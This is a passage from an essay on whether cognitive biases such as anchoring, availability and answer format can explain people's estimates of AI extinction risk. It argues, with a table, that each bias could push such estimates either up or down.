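- **Susceptibility.** People like Irving must be prone to the bias on tasks of this kind. Anchoring influences judges and estate agents, so it probably influences AI researchers too, but a group average doesn't show that it influenced him.
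- **A trigger.** Something in his situation must have set off the bias. The critic needs to know that Irving heard high numbers before he formed his view. He may instead have chosen his colleagues because he already agreed with them.
- **Direction.** The bias must push towards the view he holds. High numbers would raise his estimate, but the 5% median from the surveys, which he has probably also seen, would lower it.
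- **Size.** The bias must be large enough to explain the difference. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, estimates moved by 36% of the gap between the anchors. At that rate, hearing 50% instead of 5% would raise an estimate by about 16 percentage points, so it couldn't turn a 5% estimate into a 50% one.

Colleagues' estimates are also more relevant than a number from a wheel. If his colleagues are well informed, Irving should give their estimates some weight, and only giving them too much would be a bias. To say how much is too much, the critic would have to know how much evidence Irving's colleagues have.

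The effect of the answer format on researchers' dates does meet all four requirements, at least for the group. AI researchers were randomly assigned to one of two formats, and the fixed-years questions gave later dates, putting the 50% point 34 years away instead of 17. The experiment doesn't show which individuals' answers the format changed, because nobody saw both formats, or whether 17 or 34 years is closer to the truth.

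Anyone who attributes a view about AI risk to a bias needs to show which way the bias pushes, and people overlook this requirement more often than any other. Most of the biases in this literature could make a person either too worried about AI or not worried enough.

| Bias | How it could raise an estimate of the risk | How it could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Stories about hostile machines come easily to mind | Nobody can remember a human extinction |
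| Anchoring | A colleague says 50% | A superforecaster says 0.38% |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring how many feared technologies proved manageable | Ignoring how often AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected |
| Confirmation bias | Seeing every accident with AI as a warning | Seeing every accident that people contained as proof of control |
| Overconfidence | Turning a likely disaster into a near certainty | Turning an unlikely disaster into an impossible one |
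| Answer format | Percentages make 1% look tiny | Odds and examples of rare events suggest very small numbers |

Someone who has already decided that a view is wrong can therefore nearly always find a bias that fits it. Similarly, the physicians in Zwaan's experiment found about twice as many biases in a case after learning that the diagnosis had been wrong. With AI risk, nobody knows the outcome yet, so people assume the one they expect. Irving's critics could attribute his 50% to availability, and he could attribute their 1% to the lack of any extinction to remember. Neither explanation would be evidence of how dangerous AI is.
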